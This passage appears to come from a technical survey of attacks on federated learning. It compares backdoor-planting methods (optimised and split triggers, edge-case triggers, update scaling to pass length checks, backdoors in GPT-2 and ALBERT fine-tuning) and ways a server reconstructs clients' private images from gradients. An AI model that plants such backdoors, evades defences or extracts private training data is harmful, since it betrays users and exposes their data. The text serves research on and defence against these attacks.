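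Data poisoning alone can plant an edge-case backdoor, even though it had little effect with common inputs such as sandals. In a stronger version, the attacker trains with projected gradient descent, which periodically pulls its local model back to within a fixed distance of the global model so that the update passes a length check. In the strongest version, the attacker also scales the update, as in model replacement. Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors in image, handwriting, sentiment and next-word models with 0.5 to 1% of clients malicious. Each backdoor affects few people, but the harm can fall mainly on a small group, such as people whose handwriting or clothing is rare in the training data.

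They also proved that, under mild conditions, a model that is vulnerable to adversarial examples is vulnerable to backdoors. To see why in one case, suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a matrix W, and a small change e to the input makes the model answer wrongly. Replace W by W + (We)xᵀ/‖x‖². For the unedited x, the layer now returns Wx + We, which is what it used to return for x + e, so the model gets x wrong. The weights change by at most ‖W‖·‖e‖/‖x‖, so a small adversarial change to the input gives a backdoor that needs only a small change to the weights. For another input x′, the layer's output shifts by We(x · x′)/‖x‖², which is close to zero if x′ is nearly at right angles to x. That may well hold when x is unusual.

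### Triggers optimised against the global model

If the trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to the image, an algorithm can choose the pixels. Earlier attacks of this kind fitted the pattern to the attacker's local model. One of them reached an ASR of 100% there but a much lower one on the global model, which also contains everyone else's updates. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, therefore fitted the pattern to the current global model G and to an imagined later model G′ that has learned to ignore it. The trigger δ is the solution of

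δ* = argmin over δ of E[ L(x ⊕ δ, ỹ; G) + λ L(x ⊕ δ, ỹ; G′) ],

where G′ = argmin over θ of E[ L(x ⊕ δ, y; θ) ], starting from G.

E averages over the malicious client's own images x, with true labels y. Here x ⊕ δ is the image with the trigger on it, ỹ is the label the attacker wants, and L is the classification loss. The first term makes the trigger work on the current model. The second, weighted by λ, makes it work on G′, which is what the model would become if a server knew the trigger and trained it to label triggered images correctly. A real server would not know the trigger, but the attacker cannot predict honest updates and defences, so it uses G′ in their place.

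The client solves both problems together. For each batch, it takes several gradient steps on δ and then one step on G′ towards the correct labels. Afterwards it adds the finished trigger to part of its data, trains its local model and returns the update.

*IBA*, presented the same year by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, replaces the single pattern with a small neural network g that computes a different change for each image. The triggered image is x + g(x), and no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. At first the malicious client sends the server clean updates and trains only g, with its local model as the target. Once g works well enough, the client starts to poison its local model, with equal weight on clean and triggered images, and lowers ε round by round until the change is hard to see. It retrains g every 20 to 50 rounds to keep up with the global model. IBA also keeps the local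 model close to the global one and, like Neurotoxin, restricts the poisoning to parameters that seldom change.

These attacks require more from the attacker than a fixed pattern does. Dao and colleagues noted that malicious clients have to agree on the current trigger, and that training IBA's network to a required ASR may take longer than a server allows. They also found an error in A3FL's published code, which allowed pixel values from −2 to 2 when only values from 0 to 1 are valid. Correcting it weakened the attack considerably.

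### The BackFed comparison

Backdoor lifespans from different papers are hard to compare, because each team chose its own number of clients, attack schedule and degree of non-IID data. Dao and colleagues built their benchmark BackFed to run the attacks under the same conditions. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds without attackers, reaching 74% accuracy. The attacker then controlled 10 of the 100 clients. The server picked ten clients at random each round, so a round had one malicious client on average and sometimes none. Malicious clients poisoned 20 of the 64 images in every batch. The attack ended after 300 rounds, and honest clients trained for 300 more.

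FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, is naturally non-IID because each client is one writer. There were 3,550 clients, of which 30 took part in each round. The results below are for plain averaging without any defence, and the ASR is averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: ASR | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
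| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Trigger split among clients | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

A lifespan of 299 covers nearly the whole clean phase, so IBA's actual lifespan may be much longer. A lifespan of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot the backdoor quickly. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of the split trigger never rose above 46.1% and that of the edge-case attack peaked at 50.5%, so neither was ever far above the threshold.

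Dao and colleagues wrote that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed patterns. Their FEMNIST results support this, but their CIFAR-10 results don't. They also thought that optimised triggers do worse on small greyscale images because there is less room to optimise. This fits A3FL better than IBA, as A3FL had a lower ASR than a fixed pattern on FEMNIST.

Neurotoxin and Chameleon lost much of their advantage when the malicious clients held different data, whereas earlier experiments had given every malicious client the same dataset. Each client using Neurotoxin then computes a different mask, and each client using Chameleon trains a different encoder. Their updates point in different directions and together change many parameters that honest clients also use. An attacker who controls all the malicious clients could give them the same data, but infected phones that train on their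 owners' photos would hold different data.

The server's learning rate also affected how long the backdoor lasted. When the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way to the average in each round, the fixed-pattern backdoor took longer to establish and longer to fade. Higher rates sped up both. Dao and colleagues suggested a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

### Backdoor or adversarial example

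The highest numbers in the table overstate the effect of the poisoning. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers had an ASR of up to 60% before any malicious client had poisoned its model. These triggers were already universal adversarial perturbations, a kind of change that fools an unmodified model on many images.

A3FL's objective makes this unsurprising. Its first term searches for a pattern that makes the current global model output ỹ without changing the model, as in a search for an adversarial example. The poisoning comes afterwards and raises an ASR that may already be high. If the ASR starts at 60% and ends at 100%, at most 40 points come from the backdoor.

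The lifespan has the same problem. A trigger that fools a clean model 60% of the time is above the 50% threshold without any backdoor, and may stay there for as long as honest training leaves the model's weakness in place. Separating the backdoor's effect from that weakness would require testing the same trigger on a model trained for the same number of rounds without attackers, then subtracting its ASR from the attacked model's. The distinction matters for defence, because a server that removed every malicious update would still have a model that the trigger fools more than half the time.

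### Splitting the trigger among several attackers

Several malicious clients can also split a trigger among themselves. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, the trigger is four short bars in a corner of the image. Each of four malicious clients trains on images with only one of the bars, and the attacker later uses all four together. Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was more effective, more persistent and harder to detect than an attack in which one client trained on the whole trigger.

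The comparison changed two things, since the split attack also had four times as many attackers. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger. BackFed comes close because all its attacks control the same share of clients. In its tests, the split trigger did much worse than the fixed pattern. Dao and colleagues attribute this to random selection. In the original split-trigger attack, DBA, the attackers took part together in every attack round, and DBA became stronger when BackFed imitated this.

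Lian and colleagues therefore used 875 training runs to separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger. They compared one attacker with the whole trigger, four attackers with the whole trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. The runs in each comparison used the same data, clients and selection order. In the main setting, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random, the attackers could take part for 200 rounds, and 100 clean rounds followed.

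Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every run of all 30 settings measured, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers instead of one. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

The second range covers only cases in which the split and whole triggers had the same chance to be tuned. On small image networks, the split trigger at first trailed by up to 56.1 points because Lian and colleagues had chosen the length of the attackers' local training to suit the whole trigger. When each trigger used its best setting, the split trigger did slightly better.

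They also repeated the single-shot version of DBA, in which four attackers send scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 clean rounds, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker who had sent a single update, which agrees with the original claim. But four attackers with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more than that single attacker, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four. DBA's advantage over the single attacker came from the number of malicious updates.

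A model trained on pieces of a trigger can also learn to respond to a single piece. Dao and colleagues wrote that a DBA backdoor activates only when all the necessary pieces are present, but Lian and colleagues found no model of which this was true. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR, against 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone reached an ASR of at least 80%. This happens because each malicious client teaches the model to react to its own piece without the others. A defender who tests a model only with the full trigger can therefore miss several smaller triggers.

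Splitting the trigger among attackers helps when the pieces are far apart. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, after 100 clean rounds, the split trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was 9.6 points below the whole trigger's when the bars lay close together. It was 3.8 points above when the bars were eight pixels apart and 16.6 points above when they sat in the four corners of the image. Moving the bars to the corners hardly changed the ASR when every attacker used the whole trigger. The corner layout also did better with another network, with greyscale images and, by a smaller margin, with traffic signs. Lian and colleagues could not tell whether the distance between the pieces or their position at the edge of the image explained the gain.

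Giving attackers overlapping pieces of the trigger also helped. When each attacker trained on two neighbouring bars instead of one, the CIFAR-10 backdoor kept 10 to 14 points more ASR after 100 clean rounds, about as much as with the whole trigger.

These results come from image classifiers trained with plain FedAvg, using small image patches as triggers and five repetitions per setting. Lian and colleagues did not test semantic triggers or triggers that the attacker optimises.

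### Natural triggers and language models

Patches may not resemble the triggers an attacker would use in practice. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to portraits, and trained a hair-colour classifier to give the attacker's chosen answer for anyone wearing them. In a second task, the trigger was a small blue symbol above a stop sign.

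Their malicious clients hold clean and edited versions of the same pictures. The loss they minimise trains the model to give correct answers on the clean version and the attacker's answer on the edited one. It also pushes the model's internal representations of the two apart and penalises distance from the global model. A mask like Neurotoxin's weakens changes to important parameters. With 10 to 20% of the clients malicious, the attack reached a high ASR with little loss of ordinary accuracy and did much better than simple training on mixed data. No algorithm adjusted the sunglasses to fool the model, so adversarial examples are a less likely explanation for this result than for those of A3FL or IBA.

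Much less is known about backdoors in federated fine-tuning of language models. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang and colleagues tested a next-word task with GPT-2, a model of about 120 million parameters, and reported that the mask made the backdoor last longer there too.

Dao and colleagues later tested ALBERT, a small transformer that they fine-tuned to classify tweets as positive or negative. Malicious clients put a fixed sentence at the start of every tweet they held, labelled the tweets positive and scaled their updates as in model replacement. The ASR stayed above 95% through the 200 attack rounds and the 200 clean rounds that followed. Accuracy on ordinary tweets fell by more than three percentage points when the attack began and then recovered.

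The attacker controlled a tenth of about 660,000 clients, far more than most attackers could control. The task also had only two possible answers, so an unpoisoned model would have given the attacker's answer for some of the tweets. Neither experiment involved an assistant that follows instructions, where a backdoor could change whole replies instead of a label or a single word. Lian and colleagues list as an open problem triggers made of several pieces of text that are spread across clients in federated instruction tuning.

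## Reconstructing images by matching gradients

Gradient inversion targets the clients' data instead of the model. An honest-but-curious server that receives a FedSGD gradient has the global model and the loss function, so it can compute the gradient that any image would produce. It then searches for an image whose gradient matches the one the client sent.

### The search step by step

The attacker begins with a guess, usually an image of random noise, and repeats four steps:

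1. Compute the gradient that the guess would produce on the known model.
2. Measure the distance between this gradient and the observed one.
3. Work out how the distance would change if each pixel of the guess changed slightly.
4. Shift every pixel a little in the direction that reduces the distance.

The attack updates only the guess, not the model's parameters. Step 3 takes the derivative of a derivative, so each repetition requires more computation than an ordinary training step. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 10,000 repetitions took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

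Suppose a model predicts wx, with w = 1, a target of 0 and half the squared error as its loss. The gradient for w is then x², so a client with x = 2 sends 4. The attacker guesses 3, which would give a gradient of 9, so the squared distance between the gradients is (9 − 4)² = 25. For a guess x, this distance is (x² − 4)² and its slope is 4x(x² − 4), which is 60 at x = 3. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 therefore moves the guess to 2.4. The next step moves it to about 2.23, and further steps bring it closer to 2.

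If the attacker starts at −3, the same procedure ends at −2. The gradient there is also 4, so it matches perfectly even though the client never held −2. The attacker cannot tell from the observed gradient which of the two answers is correct.

More parameters can remove the ambiguity. If the model is wx + b, with b = 0, the server also sees the gradient for b, which is x itself, so it can rule out −2. Fan and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a real network's gradient usually fits only one input. A ResNet10 classifier for small pictures of digits has 4.9 million parameters, and each supplies one equation. One picture has 784 unknown pixels, and a batch of 128 has about 100,000. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique input, because many of the equations may carry nearly the same information. A unique input may also be hard to find.

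### The objective and its history

Most attacks of this kind solve some version of

x̂ = argmin over x of D(∇L(x, y), g) + λ R(x).

Here g is the observed gradient, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient that the guess x with label y would produce, and D is the distance between them. R is a prior that penalizes inputs that do not look like plausible images, and λ sets its weight.

The first attack, DLG (deep leakage from gradients), appeared in 2019. It used the squared Euclidean distance for D and no prior, and it searched for the image and its label together. It worked on small batches and simple networks. Its code used the Sigmoid activation function, which smoothly maps each neuron's output to the range from 0 to 1. Most later networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

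A year later, iDLG showed that an attacker can often read the label directly from the gradient. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for the score of class c is p_c − 1 if c is the true class and p_c otherwise, where p_c is the probability the model gives to c, so only the true class has a negative gradient. If a model gives cat, dog and bird the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the picture shows a dog, the three gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. This rule works for a single training example, but later methods estimate the labels of a whole batch. Fan and colleagues recovered all labels in batches of 32 ImageNet photographs and 92% in batches of 128.

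Geiping and colleagues (2020) replaced the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance,

D = 1 − ⟨∇L(x, y), g⟩ / (‖∇L(x, y)‖ · ‖g‖),

which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. The gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of 5. Gradients become shorter as a model improves, and the cosine distance keeps this from disturbing the search. As a prior they used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is low for smooth pictures and high for noise.

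Yin and colleagues (2021) added information from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the values passing through a network to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. During training, the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both, which the finished model uses instead. If clients send these averages with their updates, the attacker can add the penalty

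R(x) = Σ_l ( ‖m_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖v_l(x) − v_l‖ ),

where m_l(x) and v_l(x) are the mean and variance that the guess produces in layer l, and m_l and v_l are the client's averages. Yin and colleagues attacked batches of up to 48 ImageNet photographs, though Fan and colleagues describe the resulting images as low in fidelity.

The server can learn more from the running averages than this penalty uses. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that a client's new average is, by default, nine tenths of the old value plus one tenth of the value for its own batch. The server sent the old value, so it can calculate the batch's value. If it sent 0.50 and gets back 0.53, the batch mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. This calculation is exact only if the client took a single local step. Clients can also leave the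 averages out of their updates, and several recent attacks assume that they do.

### What weakens the attack

Most papers score a reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). A PSNR of 10 dB means a typical pixel error of 32% of the full range, 20 dB means 10%, and 40 dB means 1%. Fan and colleagues regard an image below 10 dB as useless to an attacker, and estimate that nearly all images are recognisable at 20 dB or more.

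In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the attack of Geiping and colleagues on sets of 64 images, mostly with a ResNet-18 classifier. Larger batches and higher resolution both made the reconstructions worse. Batch size matters in the toy model because, if a client averages the gradients of two examples, the server sees only (x₁² + x₂²)/2 = 4, which fits 2 and 2, but also 0 and 2.83, and infinitely many other pairs. Raising the resolution adds unknowns faster than enlarging the batch does. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528, or 49 times as many.

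Guo and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error:

‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ (1 − μ/(μ + M))^I · ‖x̂₀ − x*‖ + κ · √(2BCHW(μ + M)) / μ.

The client's batch x* holds B images with C colour channels and H × W pixels each. The attacker starts at x̂₀ and reaches x̂ after I repetitions. The constants μ and M are the lowest and highest curvature of the objective, and κ limits how far the objective's slope in one round differs from its average over many rounds. The first term vanishes as I grows, but the second remains and is proportional to the square root of the product of batch size and resolution. Quadrupling the batch size doubles the second term, and increasing the resolution from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies it by seven.

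The theorem assumes that the objective is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Even the toy objective (x² − 4)² breaks this assumption, because it has lowest points at 2 and −2. Guo and colleagues themselves blame local minima for the attack's failures on deeper networks, but a strongly convex function has no local minima other than its lowest point.

The bound is also on the total error over all pixels, which grows with the square root of the number of pixels even when the error per pixel stays the same. Dividing the second term by √(BCHW) removes batch size and resolution from it, unless they also change μ, M or κ. The theorem therefore does not explain why each image looks worse in a larger batch, which is an experimental finding.

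Repeated labels make the images in a batch harder to separate. Guo and colleagues reconstructed batches of four CIFAR-10 pictures and reached 22.0 dB when all labels differed, 20.0 when two pictures shared a label, 18.4 when three did and 14.0 when all four did. The gradient of one picture had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 to the gradient of the whole batch when two labels agreed and 0.95 when all four did, which leaves the search little information for separating the pictures. Fan and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. With batches of 32 tissue images, clients that held one class leaked more than clients that held all five (18.8 against 17.7 dB). Even clients with all five classes have many repeated labels in a batch of 32, which may be why the number of classes mattered so little.

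Gradients reveal less about a client's data when the model is well trained. The gradient is 0 for any example that the model predicts exactly, as it would have been for the toy client if its target had been 2 instead of 0. Guo and colleagues found that the gradients of different images are more alike on a trained model than on an untrained one. In the tissue tests of Fan and colleagues, the PSNR at a batch size of 32 was 19.6 dB with random weights and 17.7 dB with weights pretrained on ImageNet.

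The two teams disagree about whether a larger network makes reconstruction harder. Guo and colleagues found that a single image on a ResNet-50 was harder to reconstruct than a batch of 64 on a ResNet-18. Fan and colleagues found that reconstructions improved by 1.2 to 1.9 dB when they moved from a 10-layer to a 34-layer ResNet. A larger network supplies more equations but also makes the objective more rugged, so the effect of size may depend on how well the attacker's search handles that ruggedness.

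Several local steps, as in FedAvg, protect the client further. If the toy client takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.1, w falls from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.36. A server that treats the total change of 0.64 as a single step computes a gradient of 6.4 and an x of 2.53 instead of 2. If the server knows the learning rate and the number of steps, it can simulate both steps for every guess, and the correct guess of 2 then matches the observed change.

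Reconstruction is harder on real networks. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reached 11.5 to 15.2 dB when the server simulated the client's training exactly, and 10.5 to 11.6 dB when it treated the update as one gradient. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, had already tested nine attacks in a federation with several local steps and found that none could effectively expose the clients' data. The attack that came closest required inserting a module into the model, which made the model worse. The newer attack by Fan and colleagues did better but also weakened with more local steps, its PSNR on batches of 16 tissue images falling from 18.4 dB after one step to 13.6 dB after twelve.

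### Generators and diffusion models as priors

Total variation favours any smooth image, including a uniform grey one. A generative model is a much stronger prior because it has learned what photographs or X-rays look like.

Some attackers use a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. They keep G fixed and search for a z whose image G(z) gives a gradient that matches the client's. This leaves far fewer unknowns than searching over pixels, but it can only recover images that G can produce. Others fix z and adjust the generator's parameters until the image's gradient matches. Guo and colleagues found that this second method can recover actual pixels, but that the attack they tested worked only on networks with Sigmoid activations. They measured the inputs to the activation functions, which mostly lay between −2 and 2. Sigmoid is almost linear in that range and ReLU is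 not, so they suspect that near-linearity makes a network easier to invert. Attackers can also train a network to turn gradients directly into images, but they need a dataset similar to the client's.

Diffusion models turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time, and an attacker can steer each step with the gradient. Wang, Gan and colleagues, in *GradInvDiff*, trained diffusion models on public medical images. At each step, their attack adjusts the partly denoised image to match the observed gradient, then blends the adjusted image with the unadjusted one. The weight of the adjusted image falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so the gradient shapes the outlines and the diffusion model fills in the detail. For single pictures of blood cells on a ResNet-18, the attack reached a PSNR of 17.8 dB, compared with 11.5 for the attack of Geiping and colleagues and 14.4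 for an earlier diffusion attack. The PSNR fell to 15.0 with four pictures in the batch and 12.9 with eight.

Such a prior is trained on medical images that resemble the target. Meng, Huang and colleagues removed the need for this resemblance in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*. They used a diffusion model trained only on faces to attack single images from three datasets, two of which, LSUN and ImageNet, do not consist of faces. At each denoising step, the attack predicts the finished image, computes the gradient that this image would produce, and moves in the direction that most quickly reduces the mismatch with the client's gradient. They mix this direction with ordinary random denoising because a client may have added noise to its gradient, and an exact match would then reproduce the noise.

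### Telling the gradient's information from the prior's

A reconstruction can look convincing even when the gradient did not reveal the client's image, because the generator always produces convincing images.

To test how much the gradient contributed, Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise in an attack that searches for the input z to a generator trained on ImageNet. Given the correct label, the attack still produced images of the right kind of object, so the label and the generator had supplied the content, and the gradient was hardly needed. When the targets came from CIFAR-100, whose pictures differ from the generator's training data, the output did not even show the same subjects. An attack of this kind can reveal that a client holds pictures of a certain class, but not what those pictures look like.

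A milder version of the same test removes the gradient from only part of the method. When Wang and colleagues switched off the step that adjusts each denoised image to the gradient, the PSNR of the blood-cell pictures fell from 17.8 to 11.3 dB, so the gradient contributed much of the accuracy there. Similarly, a prior trained on faces cannot supply the contents of a photograph of a room, so most of the content in a faithful reconstruction of a room must come from the gradient.

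Valadi and colleagues tested whether the gradient holds enough information to recover an image. They started the search from the client's true image mixed with a controlled amount of noise, a better prior than any real attacker could have. If the gradient holds enough information, the search should end near the true image wherever it starts; otherwise, the result should be only as good as the starting point. On CIFAR-10, the search gave accurate reconstructions from every starting point for two image classifiers, Swin-T and SwinV2-T. For three others (ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T), the result depended on the starting point. On MaxViT-T, LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference where lower is better, rose from 0.014 to 0.131 as the noise increased.

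They also built a test that takes less compute because it runs no attack. It follows a straight line from random noise to the true image and checks at each point whether a step along the line lowers the objective more than any of ten random steps of the same length. If a random step often does better, the objective does not guide an attacker from noise to the image. The test can rule out an attack but cannot show that one will work. On ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the step towards the image nearly always did better than the random steps, yet the attack failed. At ImageNet resolution, the random steps were too weak to do better on any model, so the test could not separate vulnerable models from resistant ones.

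### How much current models leak

Valadi and colleagues concluded that reconstruction without learned priors is improbable on modern image classifiers and object detectors, even for a batch of one image. They assumed an honest-but-curious server that knows the labels and sees a gradient from a single local step. They attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet, with one photograph and 30 runs per model, and tuned the attack's settings. Only Swin-T gave a partial reconstruction, with coarse shapes and colours. The attack recovered traces of colour from SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T, and almost nothing from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. Adding a second photograph to the batch reduced the Swin-T reconstruction to noise.

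The three object detectors they tested, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, all resisted inversion when clients computed gradients in training mode, in which batch normalisation uses the current batch. In inference mode, the layer uses stored averages, which are constants. The attack recovered faint but visible shapes from YOLOv8-nano in this mode, while the other two still resisted. The line test results were consistent with this. For YOLOv8-nano, a random step beat the step towards the image in 97% of cases in training mode and in none in inference mode. For DETR, the figure was 91% in both modes because its normalisation does not change between them.

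Their explanation is that in training mode the normalisation depends on the unknown image, which makes the gradient a more complicated function of that image. Results on an older network, ResNet-18, support this explanation. In the standard version, where normalisation follows each convolution, the attack failed in training mode and succeeded in inference mode. In a variant where normalisation comes before each convolution, the attack also succeeded in training mode, even with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images.

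Fan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They think earlier attacks failed because of poor optimisation. In their test on a small network, the images that iDLG found had gradients 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true gradient. Even a very noisy copy of the true image had a gradient less than 0.1 away, so iDLG had stopped well short of a match.

Their attack, FedLeak, changes the search in two ways. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, which gave a PSNR of 21.3 dB on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.1 dB when matching all of them. It also blends the slope at the current guess with the slope at the point an ordinary step would reach. For example, if an attacker minimises x² from x = 0.5 with a step size of 1, the slope is 1 and an ordinary step moves the guess to −0.5. The slope there is −1, so the next step moves it back to 0.5, and the guess keeps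 alternating between the two points. Blending 70% of the first slope with 30% of the second gives 0.4, which moves the guess from 0.5 to 0.1 instead.

On a pretrained ResNet10, FedLeak reached 20.1 dB on ImageNet photographs in batches of 16 and 19.0 dB in batches of 64. On tissue images with twelve local steps, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of its reconstructions clearly showed the same content as the original, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack.

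A year later Zhu, Yang and colleagues, in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, reported a stronger attack on single images. They had noticed that Geiping and colleagues' attack did worse when more gradient entries were exactly zero, and that the share of zeros depends on how the network's starting weights are drawn. Their attack first matches the direction of the gradient, with extra weight on the non-zero entries, and then also matches the size of each entry. On an untrained ResNet-18 it reached 47.7 dB for a single CIFAR-10 image, against 25.5 dB for the best competing attack, and 20.5 dB for an ImageNet image, against 15.6 dB. FedLeak, run in the same setup, reached 14.0 and 11.9 dB.

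The advantage disappeared in larger batches. On CIFAR-10, the new attack's average PSNR across four kinds of starting weights fell from 41.4 dB for one image to 10.9 dB for a batch of 16, slightly below FedLeak's 12.4 dB. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may struggle in large federations where clients train longer on more data.

They also ran FedLeak's published code unchanged, and this time FedLeak beat their own attack, reversing the ranking. Unlike their setup, the code replaces the network's ReLU activations with Sigmoid and computes gradients in training mode instead of inference mode. They also found that the code adjusts the parameters of a generator instead of the pixels, and draws images at half the resolution before enlarging them.

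| | Valadi and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Five modern classifiers, three detectors | ResNet10 | ResNet-18 |
| Activation function | Each model's standard one | Sigmoid, in the published code | ReLU |
| Batch normalisation | Training mode, with inference mode as a comparison | Training mode | Inference mode |
| Images per batch | 1 | 16 to 64 | 1 in the main tests |
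| What the search adjusts | Pixels | A generator's parameters, in the published code | Pixels |
| ImageNet result | Partial on Swin-T, failure on the rest | 19.0 to 20.1 dB | 20.5 dB |

These differences explain most of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues got their main result with one image on a standard ResNet-18 in inference mode, and Valadi and colleagues also found that network vulnerable in that mode. Fan and colleagues combined Sigmoid activations with a generator whose parameters the attacker adjusts, the only pairing in which Guo and colleagues saw such an attack succeed. This pairing would also explain why FedLeak lost only about 1 dB between batches of 16 and 64, while the pixel-based attack on a ReLU network had already collapsed at 16. Nobody has changed the activation function, the normalisation mode and the type of search one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.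 Zhu and colleagues also had to adapt FedLeak to run it in their setup, which may have made it somewhat less accurate.

The dispute over whether attacks fail because the gradient lacks information or because the search is inadequate is harder to settle, since both can be true of one network. For YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, the objective changed by only about one part in ten billion between pure noise and the true image. At ordinary numerical precision the attack returned a uniform picture, and it succeeded only when Valadi and colleagues doubled the precision. The gradient contained the information, but a standard search could not use it. For models on which every run failed, they infer that many different inputs match the gradient almost equally well. Their experiments suggest this but do not prove it.

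For a standard modern network that clients train in training mode with several images per batch, the evidence favours Valadi and colleagues, but their tests were narrow. They used one target image in each setting and judged success partly by eye. They chose the ImageNet photograph because it was easy to reconstruct on Swin-T, which may have favoured the attack there. They also left out learned priors, although an earlier attack, GradViT, used a pretrained network as its prior to reconstruct full-size photographs from the gradients of vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. Valadi and colleagues add that medical imaging often uses small convolutional networks and low-resolution pictures, a combination close to those they could attack.

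## Computing training data exactly from a gradient

In some networks, the server can calculate a client's input by dividing one part of the gradient by another, instead of searching for an input that matches. In the toy model wx + b, the client with x = 2 sends a gradient of 4 for w and 2 for b, and the server divides 4 by 2 to get x.

### The weight-to-bias ratio

The same division works for a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input value. A neuron with weights w and bias b computes z = w · x + b. If ReLU follows, the neuron is active only when z is positive.

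Let c be the rate at which the loss rises as z rises. Increasing the bias by a tiny amount increases z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is c. Increasing the weight for the input value x_k increases z by x_k times that amount, so the gradient for this weight is c · x_k. For the whole neuron,

∂L/∂w = c · x and ∂L/∂b = c, and therefore x = (∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b).

The server does not need to know c, which depends on the label and the rest of the network, because c cancels. If z is negative, both gradients are 0 and the server cannot compute the input from that neuron. When a client trains on a single example, the server can compute the whole input from one active neuron, whether the input has two values or 150,528.

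Phong and colleagues described this leak in 2017. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues gave an intuition for it in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021). The classic perceptron rule corrects a mistake by adding the misclassified input to the weights, so when such a neuron learns, the weight change contains a copy of the input.

### Why a batch blends its samples

When a client trains on a batch, several samples may activate the same neuron. The weight gradient is then proportional to Σ c_i x_i and the bias gradient to Σ c_i, where the sums run over the samples that activate the neuron. Their ratio is

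Σ α_i x_i, with α_i = c_i / Σ c_k.

This is a weighted sum of the samples. The coefficients α_i add up to 1, but some can be negative because raising z may reduce the loss on one sample and increase it on another.

Suppose a client holds two records, (3, 5) and (1, 4). Only the first activates neuron 1, which has a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (3, 5), the first record. Both records activate neuron 2, which has a weight gradient of (0.7, 2.1) and a bias gradient of 0.5. The same division gives (1.4, 4.2), which is a fifth of the first record plus four fifths of the second and matches neither record.

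The simplest attacks therefore use only neurons that a single sample activates. From an unaltered layer of 1,000 neurons with random weights, Boenisch and colleagues recovered 22% of the images in ImageNet batches of 100. They recovered 26% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This would be almost impossible if each sample independently had a 50% chance of activating each neuron, because the chance that exactly one sample in a batch of 100 activated a given neuron would then be 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

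Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, explain that all images in a dataset share some resemblance to the average image. Neurons whose weights point along the average therefore fire for nearly every image, while those whose weights point the other way fire only for unusual ones. The leak grew during training. After 30 passes through the data, Boenisch and colleagues could extract 27% of the CIFAR-10 images, up from 23%, and 17% of the digits, up from 5%. Gradient matching, in contrast, usually gets harder as the model improves.

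### The convex-hull limit

A neuron's weights and bias define a boundary where z = 0. The boundary is a point if the input has one value, a line if it has two, and a hyperplane in general. The neuron fires for every sample on one side, so it can isolate a sample only if a hyperplane separates that sample from all the others.

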